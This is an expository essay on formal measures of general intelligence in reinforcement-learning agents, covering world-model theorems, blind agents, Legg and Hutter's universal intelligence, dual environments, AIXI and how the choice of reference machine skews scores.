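For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for instance, it must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent reaches 50% of the time.

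The theorem concerns transition probabilities. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If the agent meets the condition for some n greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent is only guaranteed to do half as well as the best agent, so δ = 0.5. The error is then at most 0.1 if the guarantee extends to depth 101, and at most 0.01 if it extends to depth 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it is competent at goals with enough steps. Richens and colleagues call this model a world model.

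The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible subgoals and seeing which it pursues. In a simplified example, a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The tester asks the agent to commit to the door opening either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. A good agent commits to the more likely outcome. If its choice changes at a k of about 30 as the tester varies k, the probability is about 0.3. The tester learned this from the agent's choices alone, so the information must have been in the agent's rule.

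An agent that ignores its goals cannot meet the condition for any δ below 1. A goal may specify an action, so the tester can ask for different first actions in two trials. An agent that takes the same first action in both is certain to fail at least one.

But if the surroundings are deterministic and always start in the same state, an agent can ignore everything except the goal. It can store one list of actions for each goal and play the right list. This agent satisfies the theorem, and the model in its rule is exact, because every P is 0 or 1, which makes the bound 0. Yet its builder may have supplied every list, and the agent would not notice if something unexpected happened. The paper's title says that general agents "contain" world models, which is accurate, but its abstract says they must have "learned" them, which is true only if nobody put the model there. Richens and colleagues also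 acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. They are optimal for goals they must reach immediately after their first action, but may fail at longer ones. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the value of a transition probability, so one cannot infer that probability from its choices. An agent can therefore be optimal for immediate goals without containing a world model.

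They also tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on different amounts of recorded random behaviour. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This is encouraging, although 20 states is tiny compared with a game of chess. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, agents that choose at random, and less general agents.

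### What an agent must know when conditions change

The earlier theorem keeps the goal the same and changes the conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a network of variables, some of which cause others. For a doctor deciding which patients are at high risk, the variables include diseases, symptoms and treatments. If the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a new drug, the drug may have cured some diseases and caused side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how these variables affect each other.

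The theorem assumes that the agent makes one decision, and that this decision doesn't change the variables that determine how well it turns out, as when a program classifies an image. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the conditions, since otherwise one fixed policy would work in all of them, and that the agent knows which change has occurred. Finally, the agent must cope with a large set of changes, including altering the value of any variable in the network by a fixed rule and any random mixture of such alterations.

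If the agent decides optimally under all these changes, then for almost all decision tasks of this kind its decisions determine the complete causal network behind the outcome, including variables it never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. If the agent falls short of the best expected result by at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate network. For small δ, the error in the network's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions under these changes.

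The assumption about decisions is restrictive because in most games the player's actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to hold without it, and according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions in 2025. The requirement to handle changes to every variable is harder to satisfy in a real test. Richens and Everitt suggest that an agent that handles fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full network.

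Coping with changed conditions takes more knowledge than reaching new goals does. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that change together at each step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each combination, and these probabilities generally don't show which variable causes the other. The agent needs to know that only when someone interferes with one of the variables.

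Both papers compare their results with the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which is often summarised as saying that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller follows a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. By that standard, a blind agent that always outputs 0 could count as a model of its environment.

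The newer theorems are much more informative, but they don't provide a single environment that tests general intelligence. In the original question, the environment includes the task and its scoring, so each new goal or condition makes a new environment. If a tester put all the goals into one long deterministic run and added up the rewards, the lemma would apply, and a fixed list of actions could match the best agent's total. The theorems avoid this by using the agent's response to each goal or condition separately, including responses that a single run would never reveal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* describes both proofs as querying the agent with different inputs to recover its world model. As with extended environments, the tester has to be able to put the same agent in many situations.

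### Training an ability and certifying it

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues make a claim that may seem to contradict Alexander's lemma. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), they describe general intelligence as "maximising a singular reward in a single, complex environment". An animal pursuing something like food or reproduction has to forage, fight and flee because its life is so varied. They argue that an artificial agent with a sufficiently rich stream of experience would likewise need a wide variety of abilities to maximise its reward.

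The two claims are compatible because they are about different uses of an environment. An environment trains an ability if learning agents tend to acquire the ability there. It certifies an ability if every agent with a high score has it. A worksheet of multiplication problems can teach a child to multiply, but it can't certify that the child has learned, because another child with the answer key would get the same mark. A single blind agent with a top score shows that an environment doesn't certify intelligence. The environment can still train intelligence, unless learning is likely to produce a similar agent.

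The world-model theorems give Silver and colleagues some support. If an environment forces an agent to be competent at many multi-step goals, the agent needs a world model, which could also help with goals it never practised. But Richens and Everitt warn that a simple reward signal may not be enough for an agent to learn a causal model, because its experience may not contain the necessary information. If two variables always change together, for example, the agent may not learn which one is the cause, however much it is rewarded for predicting them.

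In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander replies to Silver and colleagues by considering an ability they didn't discuss, designing reinforcement-learning agents. People can do this, so a general artificial intelligence should be able to do it too. If reward is enough for general intelligence, some environment should therefore reward agents for designing good agents. Alexander sketches an environment that repeatedly asks the agent to write a "child" agent in a given number of keystrokes, together with a proof that the child is an agent. It rewards the parent according to how good the child is. The set number of keystrokes stops the parent from earning quick rewards by repeatedly submitting very simple children.

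This environment needs a measure of how good an agent is, and Silver and colleagues don't offer one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a candidate, but the environment would have to use a computable approximation. The designer therefore needs the kind of measure that a single-environment test was supposed to provide.

Alexander considers a shortcut in which the environment rewards the agent for typing out the code of one particular, pre-chosen agent. He rejects it because typing a fixed text requires none of the ingenuity needed to design an agent. Likewise, he says, an environment doesn't teach chess if it only teaches one fixed strategy that its designer built in. This is similar to the problem with the replayer, but it affects training as well as certification, because an agent rewarded for one fixed sequence of actions has no reason to learn anything else.

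Alexander's argument shows that supporters of the hypothesis have another ability to account for, but it does not refute the hypothesis. In the workshop version, he claims only that they should establish this ability before concluding that reinforcement learning leads directly to general intelligence, and that doing so is not trivial. Silver and colleagues could reply that a rich enough environment would reward agent design indirectly, as a step towards something else. Alexander anticipates this and answers that a clever agent might find a way to skip the step, just as game-playing agents have exploited bugs. This is a reasonable worry about any environment that is supposed to produce an ability without rewarding it directly, although it doesn't show that agents would always manage to skip the step.

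Alexander objects to treating human evolution, which took place in one complex world, as evidence that a single environment can be enough. Evolution selects among random mutations and doesn't reward organisms for their behaviour. It is also unclear what the reward would be. Counting children is too simple, because a mutation that increases both fertility and sensitivity to heat could spread for many generations before a heat wave killed every descendant. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, add that animals have several objectives, such as food, water and avoiding pain, and that a single number can't represent every way of balancing them. They accept that an agent with a single reward could learn to handle new situations, but expect it to struggle with new tasks, because it would have no experience to guide it if its reward changed. An agent that receives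 separate rewards for several objectives can learn about all of them in advance.

Whether a rich environment produces general ability is therefore a question about learning processes, and answering it requires evidence about the trained agents beyond their scores in the training environment. An agent that trains in the maze with fixed lights might learn what the colours mean, or it might memorise five turns. It would score 5 either way, so the trainer would have to change the lights to find out which it had learned.

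## How does an average over all environments treat blind agents?

The replayer scores 5 in one maze but averages only 2.5 over all 32 arrangements of the lights. Averaging over more environments should therefore expose agents that look capable in only one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence extends this idea to a weighted average over all computable environments. Blind agents still score above 0 on this measure. Alexander and Hutter later described a version in which every blind agent scores 0, but so do some agents that are far from blind.

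### The formula, term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ), with w(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)).

The sum is over all environments μ in a class. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and w(μ) is the weight of μ in the average.

The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter wanted the class to be as large as possible, but most conceivable environments have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them. Computable environments can still involve chance, because a program only has to calculate the probabilities of outcomes. For example, a short program can assign equal probability to heads and tails, even though no program can predict the results of a real series of coin tosses.

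An average can't give all these environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. If every weight were the same positive number, the weights would add up to infinity. When the weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 environments can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so each of the others must have a weight below 1/1,000.

Legg and Hutter give the largest weights to the simplest environments because they follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The expected answer on an IQ test is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem, since many environments fit what it has seen so far. Legg and Hutter chose weights that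 reward agents, on average, for acting as if they are in the simplest environment that fits.

Kolmogorov complexity gives "simple" an exact meaning. The complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. To extend the idea to environments, Legg and Hutter number the environments and take the complexity of each one's number.

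Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The weights can't add up to more than 1, because the reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another. Tossing a coin for each bit would produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and no series of tosses could begin with two different programs.

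A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine one with intricate relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Doing nothing is a perfect strategy there, but the environment has a tiny weight in the average because it is complex.

### What a lucky score is worth

Three mazes with made-up complexity values show what happens to the replayer. Each correct turn now gives a reward of 0.2, so a perfect run earns the maximum of 1.

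- Maze A is the familiar one, with the lights green, red, red, green, red. Green means left and red means right.
- Maze B has the lights red, green, red, red, green, with the same meanings.
- Maze C has the same lights as A, but green means right and red means left.

Suppose the complexities are 2 bits for A and 3 bits each for B and C. The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The learner in the table turns right at the first junction and uses the result to work out what the colours mean.

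| | Maze A (weight 1/4) | Maze B (weight 1/8) | Maze C (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Reader | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

The replayer's perfect run in maze A contributes 0.25, and the other two mazes add almost nothing. The learner does worse than the replayer in maze A but comes first overall.

This order depends on the weights. With complexities of 1, 5 and 5 bits, maze A would have most of the weight, and the sums would be about 0.51 for the replayer, 0.53 for the reader and 0.46 for the learner. Averaging alone therefore doesn't ensure that a blind agent ranks below one that learns. The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine.

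Legg and Hutter give an example of luck that should count for little. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. By round 13 a sensible player says yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The program for this game must include the exception in round 13, so it should be longer than the program for the same game without the gun. The ordinary game therefore gets more weight, and saying yes is the better strategy on average.

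Some very simple environments favour blind agents. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward at each step where its latest action differs from the one before, and the rewards halve from step to step. A blind agent that alternates between "up" and "down" is optimal. Legg and Hutter's most basic learning agent records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, but it can't exploit this pattern because it doesn't take its own last action into account. They nevertheless argue that this learner has more universal intelligence than an agent that acts at random, because almost every environment has some regularity that the learner can use. They also rank it above Deep Blue, which would miss even trivial regularities outside chess. These comparisons are informal, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually difficult to tell which of two more complex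 agents ranks higher.

Blind agents can't score 0 on this measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that one computable environment always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does, and another never gives any reward. Every agent therefore scores above 0 and below 1, and part of a blind agent's score is reward that any agent would have received.

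### Pairing each environment with its opposite

Alexander and Hutter removed this unearned credit by allowing punishments, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. They included every computable environment in which each agent's expected total reward is between −1 and 1. Every such environment μ has a dual, μ̄, which gives the same observations but a reward of −r wherever μ gives r.

An environment's behaviour can depend on the rewards it has already paid, so the exact definition also reverses those. If s is the history so far and s̄ is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed, then

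μ̄(o, r | s) = μ(o, −r | s̄),

where μ(o, r | s) is the probability that μ responds to s with observation o and reward r. Agents have duals too. The dual agent π̄ responds to s as π would respond to s̄, so it acts as π would if π mistook punishments for rewards and rewards for punishments.

When π̄ plays in μ̄, each history has the same probability as its mirror image has when π plays in μ. The expected totals are therefore negatives of each other, V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ). The dual of π̄ is π, so applying the same rule to π̄ gives V(π, μ̄) = −V(π̄, μ).

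The proof also requires μ and μ̄ to have the same complexity. This isn't true on every reference machine, but Alexander and Hutter show how to modify any machine to make it true. On the modified machine, every program starts with one extra bit, which they call POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program on that, and reverses the rewards in the result. Changing the first bit turns any program for μ into an equally long program for μ̄. The machine must be able to find where the program ends and the history begins, so Alexander and Hutter encode histories so that no code is the ending of another. The idea of the extra bit comes from *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

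The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. By definition, Υ(π̄) = Σ w(μ) V(π̄, μ).
2. Since V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄), this equals −Σ w(μ) V(π, μ̄).
3. Since μ and μ̄ have the same complexity and so the same weight, this equals −Σ w(μ̄) V(π, μ̄).
4. As μ runs through all the environments, so does μ̄, so this equals −Υ(π).

So Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π) for every agent π. The terms can be summed in any order because the weights add up to at most 1 and every V lies between −1 and 1.

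If π ignores rewards, reversing them doesn't change its actions, so π̄ and π are the same agent. Then Υ(π) = −Υ(π), so Υ(π) = 0. Therefore every agent that ignores rewards scores 0, including every blind agent, even one that acts at random.

Suppose a correct turn in the familiar maze earns a reward of 0.2 and a wrong turn earns −0.2. The dual maze swaps these rewards, so the totals for the same sequence of turns in the two mazes cancel.

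| | Maze | Dual maze | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reader with a fixed rule | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reader that reverses its rule after a first punishment | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The third agent loses 0.2 at the first junction of the dual maze, changes its rule, and earns 0.2 at each of the other four. The two mazes have the same weight, so the pair adds 1.6 times that weight to this agent's score and nothing to the scores of the other two agents. The dual of this agent reverses its rule after a first reward. It gets −0.6 in the maze and −1 in the dual maze, for a sum of −1.6.

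An agent can therefore have negative intelligence. Alexander and Hutter think this makes sense for a measure of performance, but they also consider taking the absolute value of the score. Answering every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right, so a person who gets them all wrong may have done so on purpose. Alexander and Hutter regard the signed and absolute scores as equally valid measures of different things. Agents that ignore rewards score 0 on both.

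### Is 0 a fair score for a capable agent?

The reader never makes a mistake in the maze it was built for, yet it gets no more credit than the replayer. The same applies to any capable agent that never uses its rewards. A chess program with a built-in goal of winning would keep winning in the dual of chess, where winning brings punishment. It would score 0 however well it played, the same as an agent that always outputs 0.

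Legg and Hutter's reasons for using rewards offer a defence of this result. They considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it, because such an agent could have only one goal. They wanted agents to learn from their rewards what to do, and a chess program that keeps winning after a long series of punishments hasn't done so.

The symmetry also affects agents without built-in goals. An exam that reveals its mark only at the end looks identical to its dual until the last answer, so every agent behaves the same way in both and gets opposite totals. The two totals cancel, so the exam adds nothing to any agent's score. The same is true of a single game of chess that rewards only the result. A series of games can add to an agent's score, because an agent punished for winning the first game can start losing on purpose.

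Written instructions don't help either. If an environment displays a sentence saying which turns will be rewarded, its dual displays the same sentence and punishes those turns. The average therefore gives correct instructions exactly the same weight as reversed ones. Outside this average, people can usually rely on instructions, and following difficult ones without a reward at every step seems to be a large part of what we call intelligence.

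A score of 0 is reasonable for measuring how well an agent learns from rewards what it should do, but poor for measuring general ability, because it gives some very capable agents the same score as blind ones. Alexander found the same fault in single deterministic environments, although here it affects only agents that ignore rewards. Alexander and Hutter call the symmetry natural and reasonable, but not an absolute law. A designer could give more weight to environments with truthful instructions than to their duals, so that the lucky scores of blind agents would no longer be certain to cancel.

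### One environment that contains all the others

A weighted average over infinitely many environments is equivalent to a single test. Suppose that before each run a tester places the agent in maze A with probability 1/4, or in maze B or C with probability 1/8 each. The other half of the time, the agent enters an empty room where it earns nothing. The tester doesn't tell the agent where it is, so from the agent's side the setup is one stochastic environment. The replayer's expected total is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.275, which equals its weighted sum in the table.

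The same construction with all computable environments gives the universal mixture, written ξ. Let e be a sequence of observations and rewards, and let μ(e | a) be the probability that μ produces e in response to the actions a. Then

ξ(e | a) = Σ w(μ) μ(e | a).

An expected total is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. Since every probability in ξ is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the separate environments, the expected total in ξ is the same weighted sum of the separate expected totals:

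V(π, ξ) = Σ w(μ) V(π, μ) = Υ(π).

Leike and Hutter state this identity for discounted rewards and a somewhat wider class of environments. If the weights add up to less than 1, the missing probability can represent the chance that the environment ends, much like the empty room. Rearranging the infinite sums is safe when rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, it requires an extra condition, such as discounting, because an environment could give positive rewards for a very long time and then cancel them all with negative ones.

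The usual response to Alexander's lemma is to average over all environments. This average is therefore itself a test in a single environment, but the lemma does not apply because that environment is stochastic. As with the random maze, the tester must make a new random choice for every run.

A maze and its dual can be mixed in the same way, by tossing a coin before each run to decide whether correct turns give a reward of 0.2 or −0.2. Every blind agent would then have an expected total of 0, while the reader that reverses its rule would have one of 0.8.

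### The best agent in the mixture

In the mixture of three mazes, an agent that knows the probabilities can do slightly better than the learner. If the first light is red, the agent must be in maze B and can make every turn correctly. If the light is green, maze A is twice as likely as maze C, so the agent should turn left. If that turn earns no reward, the agent is in maze C and should follow the opposite rule from then on. Its expected total is 0.475, compared with 0.45 for the learner.

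AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does the same in the universal mixture. At each step it considers every environment that could have produced the history so far, and weights each one by its simplicity and by how probable it made that history. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

By definition, AIXI is optimal in the universal mixture, so no agent can have higher universal intelligence. But Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's maximal score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

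No computer can run AIXI. Leike (2016) proves this by contradiction in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could run an environment that gives 0 reward for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and the maximum reward at every step after it first does something else. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI would get no reward there and would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing. Doing something else would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would eventually do it. But then the first program would have computed AIXI's actions wrongly, which contradicts the assumption.

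For any deterministic agent that a computer can run, there is a similar environment where the agent earns nothing and a blind agent earns the maximum by starting with a different action. No such agent can beat every blind agent in every environment, so any claim that it is more intelligent than all of them depends on how much weight each environment gets.

The universal mixture isn't computable either, although a computer can approximate it. Leike describes a method for the related problem of predicting a sequence. The computer runs all programs in parallel and adds 2⁻ⁿ to its estimate whenever a program of n bits produces the sequence. The estimate never falls, but the computer can't calculate how close it is to the true value, because programs still running may yet produce the sequence.

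Leike and Hutter show that an agent can also score arbitrarily close to AIXI in the universal mixture by memorising what AIXI would do for a large enough number of steps, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. The agent needs a table of responses, because a single list of actions can't allow for everything the mixture might produce. Such a table exists for any number of steps, but no program can produce the tables for every number of steps, because it would then compute AIXI, which is incomputable.

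## Is there a neutral way to weight the environments?

In the three-maze example, the ranking depended on the weights, and someone has to choose them. A tester who doesn't want to favour any agent might start with equal weights.

### Equal weights

Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and each action pays either 0 or 1. There are four possible reward tables.

| | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|
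| Table 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Table 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Table 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Table 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If all four tables count equally, both actions have an average reward of 1/2. Trying left doesn't help the agent predict the reward for right. For example, if left gives a reward of 1, the agent could be in table 3 or table 4, and right gives 0 in one of these and 1 in the other.

An agent can do better if it may repeat an action. Suppose it has two turns in the same table. It starts with left, then repeats left if that gave a reward of 1 and switches to right if it gave 0. Its totals in the four tables are 0, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.25, while a blind agent averages 1 whatever actions are on its list. So all agents tie only if past rewards carry no information about the next one.

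The same counting works for larger problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers functions with n possible inputs and k possible outputs, of which there are kⁿ. With ten inputs and two outputs, there are 1,024 functions. An observer who has seen the outputs for nine inputs can rule out all but two functions, which disagree about the output for the tenth. If the observer initially considered all the functions equally likely, the first nine outputs have therefore taught them nothing about the tenth.

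The best-known result of this kind is Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem. It shows that all optimization algorithms, which search a set of options for the best one, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided they never try the same option twice. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) adapts this to intelligence tests. His environments have a finite number of internal states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, observation and reward. He gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 when the rewards are 0 and 1.

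The same is true of the maze with five junctions. If the correct turns no longer have to match the lights, 32 arrangements of lights combine with 32 arrangements of correct turns to make 1,024 mazes. The reader, the replayer and the learner all average 2.5 over these mazes. The learner still draws a conclusion from the first junction, but that conclusion is wrong as often as it is right.

Hibbard argues that his condition is less artificial than it looks. Physicists estimate that the universe contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits, so it has a finite number of states, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning to an earlier one. Yet people can predict much of what happens because they notice when a new situation resembles an old one. In most of the equally weighted environments, such a resemblance would not help an agent predict what comes next. Hibbard concludes that a useful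 measure must favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future, which is the purpose of weighting by simplicity. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that any notion of general learning presupposes a particular distribution of tasks.

### A sequence for every predictor to get wrong

Weighting by simplicity breaks the tie, but no agent that a computer can run succeeds in every computable environment. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves this for predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. Given any predictor, we can build a sequence by reversing its guesses. If it first guesses 0, the sequence starts with 1. If it then guesses 1, the next bit is 0. The predictor is wrong at every step, and the sequence is computable because a program can run the predictor and reverse each guess.

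For example, take a predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Reversing its guesses gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is easy to continue. A better predictor would recognise the alternation, but reversing its guesses would form another sequence that it always gets wrong. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem. A program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and use that one, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

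Legg's proof builds an environment where a given agent always fails, whereas Alexander's lemma builds a blind agent to match a given agent. A blind agent that recites the sequence from a list would get every bit right.

The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, since the program that generates it needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions. A simple predictor therefore fails on a simple sequence, which has a relatively large weight in the average. Legg also considers predictors that may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop making them. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, such a predictor must have a complexity of roughly n bits or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

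### What the choice of language can do

Which sequences count as simple depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language in which the tester measures program length. Any universal language can run programs from another with the help of a translator, so an object's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a translator. A difference of twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, although a difference that small often matters little elsewhere, such as in measuring the complexity of a million-bit string.

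Hibbard shows how a designer could exploit this. The designer picks any environment and invents a language in which the one-bit program "1" produces it. A program that starts with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 does nothing, and a program that starts with eleven 0s runs the rest as an ordinary program. The language can still express every computable environment, but the chosen one has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 0.001.

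Suppose the designer picks the maze with fixed lights, where a perfect run earns 1. The replayer then scores at least 0.5, and no agent can reach 0.501. Alexander's lemma again applies, to a close approximation. Every agent ties with some blind agent in the fixed maze, so the two agents' scores over all environments differ by less than 0.001.

Leike and Hutter prove that a designer can also choose which agent ranks highest. For any policy π that a computer can run, such as doing nothing forever, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there. They then blend the two, giving this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2 for some small number ε. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the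 blend is also a universal mixture.

With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 that the agent is in the punishing environment. While the agent follows π, both parts of the blend produce the same experiences with the same probabilities, so these odds never change. An agent that departs from π can expect a future reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it should follow π as long as the expected future reward from doing so is more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior because the threat of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

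Any computable policy can therefore score as close to the maximum as we like if we choose the right reference machine. This includes blind agents, such as one that always outputs 0, so averaging over all environments does not by itself keep blind agents from ranking near the top.

AIXI has the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but it can come near the bottom on another. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which only the first action matters. AIXI's first action brings a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

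Another of Leike and Hutter's machines gives every agent the same score, as equal weights do, if the agents have two actions and care only about their first m steps. Every program on this machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the environment reverses the agent's action on that step. All combinations of these bits have the same length and so the same weight, which means that the two actions have the same effect on average. They consider this machine unnatural, partly because even its shortest program has more than m bits.

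Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of language. An ideal predictor that weights programs by simplicity sees the correct bit after every guess, so changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent learns only about what it tries, and one that always follows π can't find out that the threatened punishment doesn't exist. In Leike and Hutter's example, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy gets only a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin.

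An agent can overcome a bad prior by exploring more, although it may have to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. This doesn't fix the measure, because the tester's weights stay the same however much the agent explores.

### Ranking without weights

A tester could try to avoid weights by saying that one agent beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. An agent that no other agent beats in this sense is called Pareto optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents, because Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal.

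No agent B can do at least as well as agent A in every environment and better in some. To do better anywhere, B must act differently from A after some history that both could reach. We can construct an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent acts as A would and nothing otherwise. A does better than B there. The program for this environment needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so the argument works even if no computer can run A.

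Comparing agents by Pareto optimality avoids the choice of weights, but it can't rank any agent below another, so even the agent that outputs 0 forever is Pareto optimal. Alexander and Pedersen's *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* instead has environments vote on which agent is more intelligent, also without numerical weights, and relates this method to Arrow's theorem about elections.

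### Simple environments decide the score

Even in a language that nobody has rigged, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny fraction of every agent's score. Hibbard points out that a less intelligent agent may get lucky early on in a few simple environments and gain a lead that a more intelligent agent can't make up in difficult ones.

Hibbard also suggests that longer programs should perhaps get more weight than shorter ones, though his reviewers discouraged the remark. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but here the programs serve as questions, and the longer ones are harder. Weights can't keep rising with program length because their sum must be finite, so a tester who took this suggestion would have to make another arbitrary decision about the length at which the weights start to fall.

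Alexander's *Extended subdomains* discusses what this means for social intelligence. A test of how an agent deals with other intelligent beings has to include one, and a program for an intelligent being is presumably long. If it adds 1,000 bits to an environment, the environment's weight falls by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, so the average would barely reflect social intelligence. Alexander acknowledges that someone could invent a language in which a known intelligent program takes only one character, so his argument assumes a language that doesn't depend on any such program.

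His solution is to use extended environments, which can run copies of the agent. In one example, which takes about 10 or 20 lines of code, the agent plays paper-rock-scissors against a copy of itself that trains twice as much. An intelligent agent then faces an intelligent opponent, even though the environment's own program is short. But the opponent is weak when the agent is weak, so an agent that always plays rock would draw every round.

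### Choosing weights on purpose

Requiring symmetry limits the designer's freedom. On the symmetric machines of Alexander and Hutter, every blind agent scores 0, so no choice of symmetric machine can bring such an agent near the top. But a designer could apply their modification to Hibbard's rigged language. The maze with fixed lights and its dual would then have a weight of 1/4 each, with almost nothing left for other environments. An agent that plays L, R, R, L, R, but reverses the remaining turns if the first one brings a punishment, would get nearly the highest possible score without looking at the lights.

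Another approach is to look for a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Müller's 2010 attempt to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, but no consistent set of such probabilities exists. A tester could instead accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but would still have to choose the standard.

Requiring short translators may not even exclude the dogmatic machines. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends on the original machine, ε and the policy π. A policy as simple as doing nothing adds very little to that length.

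Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with built-in numerical operations. People describe the physical world largely in numbers, so environments that resemble the physical world are simpler to describe in such a language and get more weight. He considers this bias useful because he thinks our idea of intelligence comes from using our minds in the physical world. A language developed for other purposes also makes the test harder to rig. But different languages would still give different weights, and a measure that deliberately favours environments like ours is less universal than the one Legg and Hutter proposed.

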